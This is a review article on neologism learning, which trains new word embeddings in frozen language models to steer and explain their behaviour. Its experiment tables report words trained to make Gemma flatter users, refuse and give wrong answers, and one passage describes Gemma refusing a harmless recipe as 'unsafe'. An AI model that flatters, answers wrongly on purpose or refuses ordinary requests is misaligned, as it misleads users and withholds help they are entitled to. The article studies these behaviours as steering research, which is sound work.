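# Neologism learning: coining new words for human and machine concepts

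## Why might understanding AI require new words?

Neologism learning adds a new word to a language model, an AI system that reads and writes text. Researchers choose the word, gather examples of the behaviour or quality it should stand for, and adjust only the model's numerical entry for that word until using it in a request produces the behaviour. The technique grew out of a broader argument about what stops people from understanding AI. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), then at Google DeepMind, made that argument in February 2025 in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They argue that existing words describe machines badly because people and AI systems divide the world into different concepts. They propose coining new words, or neologisms, for human concepts that machines should learn and machine concepts that people should learn. They published the paper that July at the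 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) as a position paper, a format for defending a view. Kim had already described the ultimate goal as a language that would let people learn from AI in *Beyond interpretability*, a 2022 keynote at the ICLR conference.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in its vocabulary, it has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token at the input. The model passes these lists through many layers of calculation, producing intermediate results called activations, and then predicts the next token. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are the numbers it calculates with, including the embeddings. In a frozen model, the existing parameters stay fixed, but researchers can still add a new token and train only its embedding. The model then behaves exactly as it did before on any request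 that doesn't contain the new word.

Interpretability research tries to find out why a model produces the output it does. Researchers can't work out the reasons from the model's design alone, because training, not an engineer, sets each parameter. To build a probe, a common tool, they choose a property, such as grammatical structure or the truth of a statement, and train a simple readout to detect it in the model's activations. Researchers doing this kind of work usually start from a human idea, and Hewitt and colleagues think this is part of the difficulty.

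### Two sets of concepts

Hewitt and colleagues assume that humans and machines share some concepts, but that each also has concepts the other lacks. "Concept" here loosely covers ways of grouping things, ways of judging them, and skills. They add that even concepts that seem shared may not match exactly, since a model's notion of sentiment or of high-quality code probably differs from the human one. If that is right, understanding a model and controlling it become a single problem of communication. People need a way to tell the machine what they mean, and a way to refer to concepts that only the machine has.

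There is decent evidence that language models' concepts only partly overlap with human ones. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) took 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments, in which people had rated how good an example each item was of its category. They clustered the items by their representations in more than 40 language models. The clusters agreed fairly well with the human categories, scoring about 0.55 at each model's best layer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Agreement about typicality was much worse, with correlations below 0.2 for most models. A model may separate birds from furniture but capture little of people's sense that a robin is a very good example of a bird. However, Shani and colleagues computed those correlations from input embeddings alone, so a model could do better on words in context.

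The standard example of a concept that only machines have comes from the board game Go. In the second game of the 2016 match between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's 37th move astonished expert players, and AlphaGo went on to win. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the move reflected a general pattern that people had not thought of and still have not identified. They word this as a guess, and a single surprising move could also come from deep calculation with ordinary concepts.

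Chess provides firmer evidence. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) found many human chess concepts in its network, although it had never seen a human game, so its concepts overlap substantially with ours. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and humans lack. AlphaZero picks a move by searching a tree of possible continuations. The researchers paired the continuation it preferred with inferior ones from the same search and looked for a direction in the network's activations that separates them. Formally, they looked for the vector *v* with the smallest sum of absolute entries such that *v*·*z*⁺ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻ at every step, where *z*⁺ and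 *z*⁻ are the activations along the better and the worse line.

Each such vector is a candidate concept. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if it was teachable, meaning that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero improved on new positions after training on examples of it. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also required the concept to be novel, meaning that its vector was easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

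Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the remaining concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's continuations for them, and then faced new puzzles that drew on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The players' scores rose from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, from 4 of 12 to 7 of 12, from 3 of 12 to 5 of 12, and from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15, for a total of 13 of 52 before and 24 of 51 after. Performance rose on 8 of the 13 concepts and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, which seems right. Four people is a tiny sample, and the lessons may have just primed the players to look for odd moves. The grandmasters also weren't tested with lessons from randomly chosen positions, a comparison that was made for the weaker versions of AlphaZero.

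So there is some evidence that M−H is not empty and that experts can learn from it. It is weaker evidence that we need new words, because Schut and colleagues deliberately bypassed language and taught the concepts by example. They do report that the concepts were hard to describe. They summarized one as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", but warned that labels oversimplify, and they suggest that a truly novel concept may need its own term.

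### What a new word would add

The plainest benefit of a new word is that it lets people refer to a concept concisely. Chess players talk about forks and pins because describing the arrangement of pieces each time would be tedious. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of the Dutch *gezelligheid*, roughly a sense of warmth and cosiness in company, which English speakers need a whole phrase to express. They distinguish referring to a concept from understanding it. A new word lets people talk about something they do not yet understand, but they still have to learn the concept. To make that possible, Hewitt and colleagues ask that a new concept lie just beyond what its learners already know, as AlphaZero's ideas perhaps did for world chess champions.

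Words also tend to settle at a useful level of abstraction. No language has a word for the exact placement of the chairs around one particular table, since nobody would use it twice, and few words are as general as "thing". Hewitt and colleagues see the same two extremes in the study of AI. The full calculation inside a network describes its behaviour exactly but doesn't help anyone understand it. A remark such as "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for a positional advantage" is easy to understand but too vague to let anyone control the program or trust it. Good words do fall between these extremes, but natural languages get there by selection, as speakers coin words all the time and drop most of them. A word coined in a laboratory hasn't gone through that selection, so whether its level of abstraction is useful depends on how well the examples behind it were chosen.

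A third attraction of new words is that they can be combined with existing ones. If *good*_M means whatever a model rates as a good answer, and this matches the human notion except that the answers run long, a user can ask for a short *good*_M answer and check whether the result is both good and short. Hewitt and colleagues offer this sort of practical success as a test of a new word, but they do not claim that passing it proves the word faithfully captures the model's inner workings.

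Finally, new words can guard against confirmation bias. In 2017 OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network whose activation tracked the sentiment of text reasonably well, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept *sentiment*_M, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways that nobody has yet worked out. Anyone who writes about neural networks could adopt this habit, since it requires no training and no new token.

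This is also an old worry in AI. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) complained about what became known as wishful mnemonics. By giving pieces of code names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL, programmers assumed what the code was supposed to demonstrate. McDermott's advice, reproduced in the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023), is to call the main loop G0034 instead and see whether anyone still believes that it understands something. Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You* quotes a companion example, in which a program's stored "fact" that happiness is a state of mind becomes the much less impressive claim that happiness is a G1073. McDermott's test is stricter than the subscript, because G0034 suggests no meaning, whereas a reader in a hurry will skip the M in *sentiment*_M and see only the ordinary word.

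### Four objections

Hewitt and colleagues respond to four opposing views, the first of which is the hope that scale will solve the problem. In a few years, language models went from barely coherent paragraphs to competent poetry and code. If that trend continues, the differences between H and M might be expected to shrink until they vanish. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap only seemed to be closing while machines were still approaching human level. They expect adversarial examples to persist. These are inputs in which a trivial change, such as one meaningless word, drastically alters the response, and people cannot follow their logic. Superhuman systems should widen the gap, they argue, because "by definition, we do not yet know how to do what we can't".

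A machine can do something better than people without using different concepts. Schut and colleagues write that superhuman ability could come from raw computing power, as well as from new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge or from knowledge that people lack. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 conflict on whether human and machine concepts converge.

Much of the case for convergence goes back to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises it as the claim that increasingly capable models approach a shared statistical representation of the world, whatever their architecture, training data or medium. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that common similarity scores rise with model size even when the representations are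 unrelated. The chance level of one widespread family of scores grows in proportion to *d*/*n*, where *d* is the width of the representations and *n* is the number of inputs compared, so wider models look more alike. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs, so their best match tends to be higher by chance. When Gröger and colleagues estimated the chance level by shuffling the pairing of inputs and corrected for it, most of the global convergence disappeared, but the models still represented the same inputs as neighbours.

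Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting for the best match over layers can itself remove the global trend, so the dispute remains open. In any case, this literature compares models with one another, and two models could converge perfectly on a concept that no person has.

Comparisons with people bear more directly on H and M. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, tested how well image-recognition networks predict the activity of neurons in monkey visual cortex. Predictions improved with recognition accuracy up to about 70% on ImageNet, a standard test, then got worse. They found a similar reversal when comparing the parts of a picture that people mark as important with the parts that drive a network's decision. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and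 Generalization in AI Models* (2026) reports instead that better vision models are more like one another and closer to human visual cortex. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) compares errors on distorted images and finds that no model agrees with people nearly as closely as people agree with each other.

The broadest test for language models is *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which ran 50 models through 258 published experiments on commonsense reasoning. Larger models matched average human judgments better, but progress was far slower than in mathematics or coding. On text experiments, the best model reached an R² of 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect fit and inconsistency in human answers limits the achievable score to about 0.93. Wu and colleagues saw no sign that superhuman models become less human-like. However, only 11 of the experiments had accuracy figures, and on those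 Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.73 while people scored 0.79, so the study barely tests the kind of machines that Hewitt and colleagues have in mind.

A chess network of grandmaster strength comes closer. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the network's early layers, but only 50 to 65% in its deep layers. They conclude that the network's representations become alien as they become more geared towards winning. The drop in accuracy could also occur because the network has discarded information it no longer needs by the time it chooses a move.

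On balance, the gap has not closed, and scale is narrowing it only slowly. The prediction that it will widen once machines surpass people has some support from work on vision but very little from work on language.

The second objection is that existing words suffice. People often extend their knowledge by combining old words into longer descriptions, so perhaps interpretability only needs better methods for translating machine concepts into English. Hewitt and colleagues largely concede this, accepting that it may be possible to describe any concept in existing words, though the description may be long and cumbersome. They argue that new words are more concise and can be reused. Without the word "house", speakers would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they would have no "houseboat" or "courthouse".

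This is a good reason to want new words, but it doesn't establish the claim in the paper's title. If every machine concept has an English description, people *can* understand AI with their existing vocabulary, only more slowly, and a neologism is an abbreviation. The paper's distinction between reference and understanding supports a better argument. A description may exist that nobody knows yet, and a word that already picks out the concept gives people something to investigate in the meantime. The strength of the objection would then depend on how easily someone, possibly the model itself, can produce the description.

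The third opposing view is that interpretability lacks rigour and that words are irrelevant. On this view, a complete map of a model's circuits and features, and of what each one does, would let researchers inspect its whole decision-making process. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that such maps can keep up as models grow. They also note that biologists have mapped the entire nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* without coming to understand the worm. The comparison is imperfect, since a wiring diagram leaves out much of how neurons behave, while researchers can record every number in an artificial network. But researchers still do not understand the models even with all those numbers, which supports Hewitt and colleagues' argument. Maps and words may not be competing approaches, however, because someone has to label the features on a map, and the advice about *sentiment*_M applies to those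 labels too.

Finally, some researchers regard exact mechanistic understanding, with as little abstraction as possible, as the gold standard. The paper's first reply is to ask which level would count as exact, since a network could be described by its layers, circuits, single units, code, silicon or atoms. This is a good reply to anyone who wants no abstraction at all, but few people do. Researchers who reverse-engineer networks already use abstractions such as circuits and features. The open question is whether the useful abstractions fit into a sentence. The paper's second reply is stronger here, because taking a network apart only moves information from machine to person, whereas a shared word can also carry a human concept to the machine.

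### The claim and the method

Hewitt and colleagues say that their position does not depend on any particular implementation. The premise about H and M could be true even if training embeddings turned out to be a poor way to make words. The method could also work without the premise being true. Two of the paper's three small experiments teach a model words for longer responses and more varied responses, which are human concepts that English already expresses. Success in these experiments is evidence that a trained word can control a model, but it leaves open whether models have concepts that people cannot yet name. Only the third experiment, which uses a word for the model's own standard of a good answer, tries to convey a concept from the model to people.

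In a later blog post, *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt makes the broad claim more strongly, writing that models derive "alien concepts" from trillions of tokens of text and from varied training signals, and that existing human languages are inadequate for representing them. Hewitt also gives a practical reason for building the words inside the model, which is that researchers can then explore the concept using the model's existing ability to understand language and the way phrases combine. This depends on whether a trained embedding behaves like a word in general or merely switches a behavior on, which has to be tested.

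## How is a model taught a new word, and how well does the word control it?

Hewitt and colleagues sketched a training procedure in their position paper and tried it on Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. Later that year, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested it more thoroughly on the newer Gemma-3-4B-IT in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), which they presented at ICLR in 2026.

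### The training procedure

Researchers begin by adding a token to the vocabulary, which adds a column to the model's embedding table. They fill the column by copying the embedding of an existing word unrelated to the concept, so that the new word's meaning comes only from the training examples. The position paper used "Ensure", and the later experiments used "accurate" for three concepts about length and "single" for four others. But when Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma in plain English for an "accurate" answer, it wrote 597 words on average instead of its usual 787, so the word they trained for short answers probably favored shorter answers even before training.

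Next, they take ordinary instructions, such as "How do I get promoted?", and append a sentence like "Give me a [new word] answer." They pair each prompt with a chosen response, which shows the concept, and a rejected response, which is usually the model's default answer. The data contains no definition of the word, so the model has to learn its meaning from the contrast between the responses.

Training then adjusts only the new embedding to minimise the average loss over the examples, where the loss measures how far the model is from the desired behaviour. Hewitt and colleagues also block the model from writing the new word, though it can still read it.

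Their preferred loss is called APO-up. It extends direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard way of training on pairs of better and worse responses. Let *x* be the prompt, *y*⁺ the chosen response and *y*⁻ the rejected one. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives a response with the current embedding, and *p*₀ the probability with the starting embedding. The loss for one example is

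L = −log σ( β log [p(y⁺|x) / p(y⁻|x)] − β log [p₀(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁻|x)] ) − log σ( β log [p(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x)] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, set to 0.2 in the position paper.

The first term, ordinary DPO, measures how much more strongly the model favours the chosen response over the rejected one than before training. The second term measures how much more likely the chosen response has become, regardless of the rejected one. Both terms start at log 2, or about 0.69, because nothing has changed yet, and shrink towards zero as training succeeds.

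The second term is needed because DPO depends only on how likely the chosen response becomes relative to the rejected one. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that DPO can therefore make the chosen response less likely. Suppose β is 0.2, and training raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 10 and lowers that of the rejected response by 5. The first term is then 0.05. It is also 0.05 if the chosen response falls by 10 and the rejected one by 25, although the model is now much less likely to give the desired answer. The second term is 0.13 in the first case and 2.13 in the second. In early experiments by Hewitt and colleagues, both probabilities fell and the model's text degenerated. Adding the second term made training much more stable.

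Both of Hewitt's papers print a plus sign in place of the minus sign inside the first term. This seems to be an error, since the position paper describes the term as "relative to the original likelihood ratio". With a plus, the term would penalize most heavily the pairs on which the model began furthest from the desired behaviour, instead of measuring change from the starting point. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) uses the minus sign, which agrees with the DPO formula that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give.

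Researchers were already training embeddings inside frozen models before neologism learning. In soft prompting, a technique from 2021, they train one or more embeddings and place them in front of every input for a task. The mathematics is nearly the same, but a neologism goes inside an ordinary sentence, and the user decides when to use it and what to say around it. The model's behavior is guaranteed to stay the same only on prompts without the word, so experiments are needed to find out what else changes when someone uses it.

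### Length and diversity

The position paper's first experiment addressed a weakness of Gemma 2B, which wrote answers that were too short even when given a target length. Hewitt and colleagues took 700 instructions from LIMA, a dataset of varied questions, and added a request for either 400–600 or 600–1,000 words. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a stronger model, answer each one and told it how many words to add or cut until the length was right. They used the corrected answer as the chosen response and Gemini's first attempt as the rejected one. The new word replaced "Ensure" in "Ensure that the response is between 600-1000 words".

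On new instructions, ordinary Gemma never met either limit, but with the new word it often did. The instructions still gave the numbers in English, so the word did not set the length by itself. It is closer to an "ensure" that the model actually obeys. Longer answers were not necessarily good. A sample tiramisu recipe reached the required length partly by adding troubleshooting tips and a conclusion, but it never uses the ladyfingers in its ingredient list.

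The second experiment taught a word for variety. Gemini wrote a series of answers to each instruction, seeing its earlier answers and trying to give a different one each time. The latest answer was the chosen response, and the one before it was the rejected response. Hewitt and colleagues then tested the word on a game in which the model guesses a secret number from 1 to 9. Random guessing has a 1 − (8/9)¹⁰, or 69%, chance of finding the number within 10 guesses, and a chance of over 99% within 40. Without the word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, and its chance was still only about 20% after 100 guesses, close to the 2/9 expected from guessing only those two numbers. The new word made the guesses more varied and sharply raised the chance of success.

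This is a nice demonstration because the training data had nothing to do with guessing numbers. But Hewitt and colleagues compared the word only with ordinary Gemma and with perfectly random guessing, so the experiment doesn't show whether simply asking for varied guesses would have worked too.

### Seven simple concepts and five harder ones

The later paper covers more concepts and uses a common yardstick, the share of the gap closed:

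gap closed = (score with the method − base model's score) / (training data's score − base model's score)

Park and colleagues trained the word "~short" to produce answers of under 50 words. Answers averaged 303.1 words from their base model, Mistral 7B Instruct, 41.2 in the training data, and 53.0 from the model with the new word. The word therefore closed (53.0 − 303.1)/(41.2 − 303.1), or 95.5%, of the gap between the base model and the training data. A score above 100% means that the model went further than its training data, which isn't always an improvement.

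Hewitt and colleagues trained one word for each of seven concepts. A strong language model wrote three chosen responses to each of 700 LIMA questions, which made 2,100 training examples per word. They tested each word on 100 other LIMA questions, counting words or sentences where they could and otherwise asking Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate the answers from 1 to 10. The last two columns below show the same measure for two alternatives: training the word with a plain likelihood loss, which only makes the chosen responses more probable, and putting ten examples in the prompt without training.

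| Concept | Gemma's default | Training data | Learned word (APO-up) | Learned word (likelihood) | Ten examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | 778 words | 1,512 words | 36% | 4% | not tested |
| Short text | 787 words | 90 words | 105% | 103% | not tested |
| Single sentence | 42.9 sentences | 1.2 sentences | 98% | 99% | 71% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 0.3% of words | 9.0% of words | 103% | 30% | 13% |
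| Flattery | 1.6 out of 10 | 8.5 out of 10 | 103% | 65% | 30% |
| Refusal | 1.3 out of 10 | 9.1 out of 10 | 95% | 79% | 67% |
| Wrong answers | 1.3 out of 10 | 7.6 out of 10 | 103% | 110% | 49% |
| Average | | | 92% | 70% | 46% |

These are strong results for a single embedding, except on long text, where answers reached only about 1,040 words. This may be partly due to the starting word, "accurate", which pushes Gemma towards shorter answers. The likelihood loss averaged 70%, but its results were uneven. It matched APO-up on brevity and did slightly better on wrong answers, but did much worse on flattery and the word "like". The rejected responses seem to help most when the concept is a style that could easily get lost in an otherwise normal answer.

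Hewitt and colleagues tested the ten-example prompt on only five of the concepts, and the learned words averaged about 100% on those five. The fair comparison is therefore 46% for the examples against about 100% for the learned words, although each word had 2,100 examples to the prompt's ten. With the same prompt, the more capable Gemini 2.5 Flash closed 96% of the gap and Gemini 2.5 Pro closed 86%, but both closed only about 40% on the wrong-answer concept. A learned word therefore has a large advantage over examples in a small model. There may be much less to gain in a large one, but this is untested because Hewitt and colleagues did not train words in either Gemini model.

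They also tried five concepts chosen at random from AxBench, a benchmark for methods of steering language models. Each answer had to include the concept, such as islands, payments or forms of the word "write", while responding to an unrelated instruction. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria, which were including the concept, fluency and following the instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any one makes it zero. With the learned words, Gemma scored between 1.54 and 1.91, compared with between 0 and 0.4 when the prompt didn't mention the concept.

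The word for payments did worst. It got full marks for the concept but only 1.56 for following the instruction, so the responses seem to have focused on the theme at the expense of the question. The training responses are a harder comparison, because Gemma wrote them after reading an English description of the concept. They averaged 1.82 and the learned words averaged 1.79, so a single trained embedding worked about as well as the description it replaced.

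### Learned words against LoRA and plain English

*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* describes neologism learning as a kind of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which makes LoRA an obvious comparison. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. Park and colleagues compared the two methods on "~short" and on "~kidmode", a word for answers that a primary school child could follow. Unlike Hewitt's group, they used rejected responses that were close to the opposite of the concept. These were 400 to 450 words long for "~short" and contained doctoral-level technical detail for "~kidmode".

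The learned word had 4,096 trainable numbers and LoRA had 3,407,872, or 832 times as many. Training time differed far less, because training even a single embedding requires running calculations back through the whole network. A pass through the "~short" data took 50 minutes for the word and 80 for LoRA.

On "~kidmode", the word closed 69.2% of the gap and LoRA closed 60.3%. On "~short", LoRA scored −16.5%, worse than no training, because the model sometimes repeated sentences until it hit the length limit. Park and colleagues also report 86.9% using LoRA's median answer, but the other two numbers in the formula are means.

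These results don't show that learned words beat LoRA in general. Park and colleagues used mostly the same settings for both methods, though "~kidmode" got ten passes through the data and LoRA five, and they didn't look for settings that suited LoRA. They acknowledge that the repetition limits the comparison. It is a sign of bad training rather than a limit to what LoRA can do. Park and colleagues also argue that a learned word leaves the default behaviour available, while a fine-tuned model has only one way to respond. This is convenient, but a user can also restore the default behaviour by unloading a LoRA adapter.

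Park and colleagues also compared the learned words with plain English by giving the untrained model the same instructions they had used to generate the chosen responses. For "~short", the instruction to answer concisely in under 50 words closed 94.8% of the gap, about as much as the learned word (95.5%). For "~kidmode", the English instruction closed much more of the gap than the learned word, 85.7% compared with 69.2%.

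Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, found a similar tie with a different training method. They ran the same frozen model twice, once with an English instruction such as "Answer in French" and once with a new token in its place, and trained the token until the model's predictions matched in both cases. Used one at a time, the tokens were about as effective as the instructions. Since they were trained to reproduce the model's response to the instructions, a tie is roughly the best result to expect.

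Hewitt's seven concepts have the same origin. The strong model that wrote the chosen responses was following English requests such as "Be as concise as possible" and "Flatter the user in your answer as much as possible". In nearly all these experiments, then, the new word was trained to stand in for an existing English description, which doesn't answer the objection that existing words suffice.

The position paper's word for Gemma's own standard of a good answer is an exception, because nobody wrote that standard down beforehand. Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma rate several of its own answers to each question, then used the highest-rated as the chosen response and the lowest-rated as the rejected one. The word had a modest effect. Gemma rated its answers 3.8 out of 5 on average when asked for "extremely" good ones in the new sense, and 3.2 when asked for "extremely not" good ones.

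Skills might also get around the objection, since people can often do things that they struggle to put into instructions. In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) train new words for skills instead of styles, aiming to extend a model without damaging its existing abilities. They train each word on a dataset devoted to one skill and describe the result as procedural knowledge stored in a token.

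### Learning a word from its definition

In *Concept Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2026) tried to teach Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, a new word from written definitions. They had GPT-5 write 20 paragraphs defining hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by a language model, and replaced all 102 occurrences of the word with a new token. They then trained the token's embedding to make the text of the definitions as predictable as possible for Llama. The training data included no examples of the behaviour and no rejected responses.

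Sastre and Rosá tested the token by asking the model 1,000 trivia questions without giving it any sources. Telling the model not to generate [new token] cut hallucinated answers from 28.7% to 21.9%, while telling it to generate [new token] raised them to 31.2%. The token had clearly captured part of the concept, but it didn't make the model more reliable. When told not to generate [new token], the model declined to answer more often, so correct answers also fell, from 25.1% to 17.6%. Precision, the share of attempted answers that were correct, fell from 46.7% to 44.6%. The plain instruction "Do not generate hallucinations" cut hallucinated answers further, to 19.1%, with about the same precision. Sastre and Rosá suggest that the model can't predict which of its answers will be wrong, a problem that a word for hallucination wouldn't fix.

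The learned word did better on their second concept, recasting, a language-teaching technique in which the teacher repeats a pupil's sentence correctly without pointing out the mistake. Sastre and Rosá used 306 short answers by Uruguayan schoolchildren learning English, 215 of them with errors. Given the learned word, the model recast 62% of the faulty answers. Given the ordinary word "recasting", it recast only 17% and corrected most of the rest openly. With all the definitions in the prompt, it recast 94% of the faulty answers but also "corrected" 90% of the error-free ones, compared with 54% for the learned word. The definitions also made the model less likely to obey an instruction to ask a follow-up question, which it did 63% of the time, compared with 98% for the learned word.

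So a learned word can work better than the equivalent English word, at least when the English word is a technical term that a small model handles badly. It can also interfere less with other instructions than pages of explanation do. Sastre and Rosá did not test the obvious intermediate option, a single sentence telling the model to repeat the pupil's answer in corrected form without mentioning the error.

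They also tested whether a token can hold new facts. One trained on the Wikipedia article about the Eiffel Tower let the model answer questions about the tower accurately. Another, trained on a 35-page article about an invented "Austral Tower" in Montevideo, conveyed that the tower was a famous landmark in Uruguay, but the model made up names, dates and heights. The embedding's limited capacity probably doesn't fully explain this, since earlier work had trained single embeddings that made a frozen model reproduce long passages exactly. When a token is trained on many different passages, one embedding has to fit them all, and it seems to keep only the general idea. With every other parameter frozen, the new word works best when it refers to something the model already knows.

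## Can a model explain what its new word means?

The first attempt to learn a machine's concept through a new word was *good*_M, which Hewitt and colleagues trained on Gemma's ratings of its own answers. The answers Gemma wrote with the word give some idea of what it rates highly. Its extremely *good*_M tiramisu recipe was effusive and used rich language. Gemma had often given refusals its lowest ratings, and when asked for an extremely not *good*_M recipe, it refused, claiming it couldn't provide unsafe recipes.

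People could have learned both of these things by reading the rated answers, without training a word. The average ratings, 3.8 for "extremely good" answers and 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones, are also hard to interpret. Gemma tends strongly to give 4 out of 5, so even the "extremely good" answers averaged slightly below its most common score. Hewitt and colleagues give no average for answers written without the word, and refusals in the "not good" group could account for the whole difference. They also didn't try the ordinary English word "good". The experiment shows that the word came to reflect something about Gemma's ratings, but it didn't give anyone a standard of quality they couldn't already describe.

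### Asking the model for a definition

A more direct approach is to ask the model what the word means. Hewitt and colleagues did this in their later paper with the words they had trained for Gemma-3-4B-IT, and they call the answers self-verbalizations. Names such as "~wrong" are only labels for the researchers. The model receives an embedding, not the letters, so if Gemma describes such a word correctly, it must be getting the meaning from the embedding.

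The simplest approach is to ask the model for synonyms. To get richer descriptions, Hewitt and colleagues wrote a questionnaire with four requests, each in three wordings. They asked Gemma to list five synonyms for the new word, describe what responses of that kind are like, describe the sentiment with which it would respond, and write an instruction that would cause the behaviour. The first wording gave no reason for asking. In the second, the user was trying to understand the model's behaviour, and in the third, to understand it as a language model. Every question ended with the phrase used in training, "Give me a [new word] answer", so that the word would have its usual effect.

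The researchers also wrote the opening of each reply, such as "responses are characterized by", and let Gemma continue from there. Without a forced opening, a model often treats the new word as a typo, probably because it has learned to read the word but not to write it. The opening pushes the model to supply a meaning without suggesting a particular one. Gemma would probably complete the sentence just as fluently for an untrained embedding, so a plausible description is weak evidence by itself.

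Hewitt and colleagues therefore check each description with a plug-in evaluation. They replace the learned word in the prompt with the description and use the gap-closed formula to measure whether the same behaviour follows. For example, Gemma gave "statement" as a synonym for the single-sentence word. Its answers averaged 42.9 sentences by default and 7.0 when the prompt asked for "a statement answer", while answers in the training data averaged 1.2. The synonym closed (7.0 − 42.9)/(1.2 − 42.9), or 86%, of the gap, compared with 98% for the learned word.

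The questionnaire produces too much text to use directly, so Gemini 2.5 Flash condensed Gemma's twelve replies, along with Gemma's replies to nearly identical questions without the new word, into a single instruction.

| Concept | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | 39% | −1% | 24% ("voluminous") |
| Short text | 110% | 36% | 58% ("identical") |
| Single sentence | 98% | 86% | 86% ("statement") |
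| Frequent use of "like" | 32% | 2% | 5% ("single") |
| Flattery | 100% | 17% | 33% ("unparalleled") |
| Refusal | 76% | 23% | 44% ("nonfunctional") |
| Wrong answers | 127% | 13% | 24% ("tiny") |
| Average | 83% | 25% | 39% |

The long descriptions scored close to the learned words' 92% average. Single synonyms did much worse, and the last column overstates their performance because Hewitt and colleagues picked the best synonym after seeing the scores.

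### "Lack" and other machine-only synonyms

The idea of plugging descriptions back in came from an informal early experiment. Hewitt and colleagues trained a word on single-sentence answers, then prompted Gemma for ten synonyms. The response defined the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed "no", "lack", "absence", "void" and six others. According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, the team had hoped for something like "short" or "concise" and at first considered this a negative result.

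Then they asked Gemma for "a lack answer" to various questions. Its average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, closing 65% of the gap. Its tiramisu recipe shrank to three ingredients and the word "Repeat". The effect also appeared in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no access to the learned word. Its median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4.

Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning an ordinary word that makes a model behave as the learned word does, though people see no link in meaning. The blog post suggests that "lack" describes the learned word better than "single-sentence" does, because a plain request for a single-sentence answer doesn't produce the same terse tone. If so, Gemma had picked up a quality of the training answers that the researchers' label left out. However, this suggestion is based on how the answers read, not on a measurement of terseness.

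"Lack" is perhaps less alien than the term suggests, since a person asked for "a lack answer" might well guess that something should be missing. The ungrammatical prompt alone doesn't explain the result, because "record", another of Gemma's suggestions, left its answers at 42.8 sentences. The effect transferred to Gemini, but both models come from Google and may have learned from similar data. A test on another company's model would be better evidence of whether models in general share the synonym.

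Many of the other synonyms seem to be left over from the word whose embedding the researchers copied as the new word's starting point. The word for frequent use of "like" began as "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone", which had almost no effect. The flattery word also began as "single", and asking for an "unrivaled" answer closed 25% of the gap. Hewitt and colleagues count "unrivaled" as a machine-only synonym, but a person can easily see it as combining "single" with praise. The single-sentence word in the main experiments began as "accurate", and in one reply Gemma offered an example of an "accurate" answer.

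Park and colleagues saw the same thing in Mistral 7B. The embedding for their new word "~short" started as the embedding for "general", and Mistral described its synonyms for the new word as similar in meaning to "Average". A synonym list therefore mixes what training added with what the embedding already meant. Asking the model the same questions about the starting word would help separate the two.

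### What plug-in evaluation proves

A high plug-in score shows that a description causes the behaviour, as far as the chosen measure can detect, but not that the description is correct. "Lack" is a poor definition of a single-sentence answer but closed 65% of the gap, while "lengthy", an excellent synonym for the long-text word, closed only 13%.

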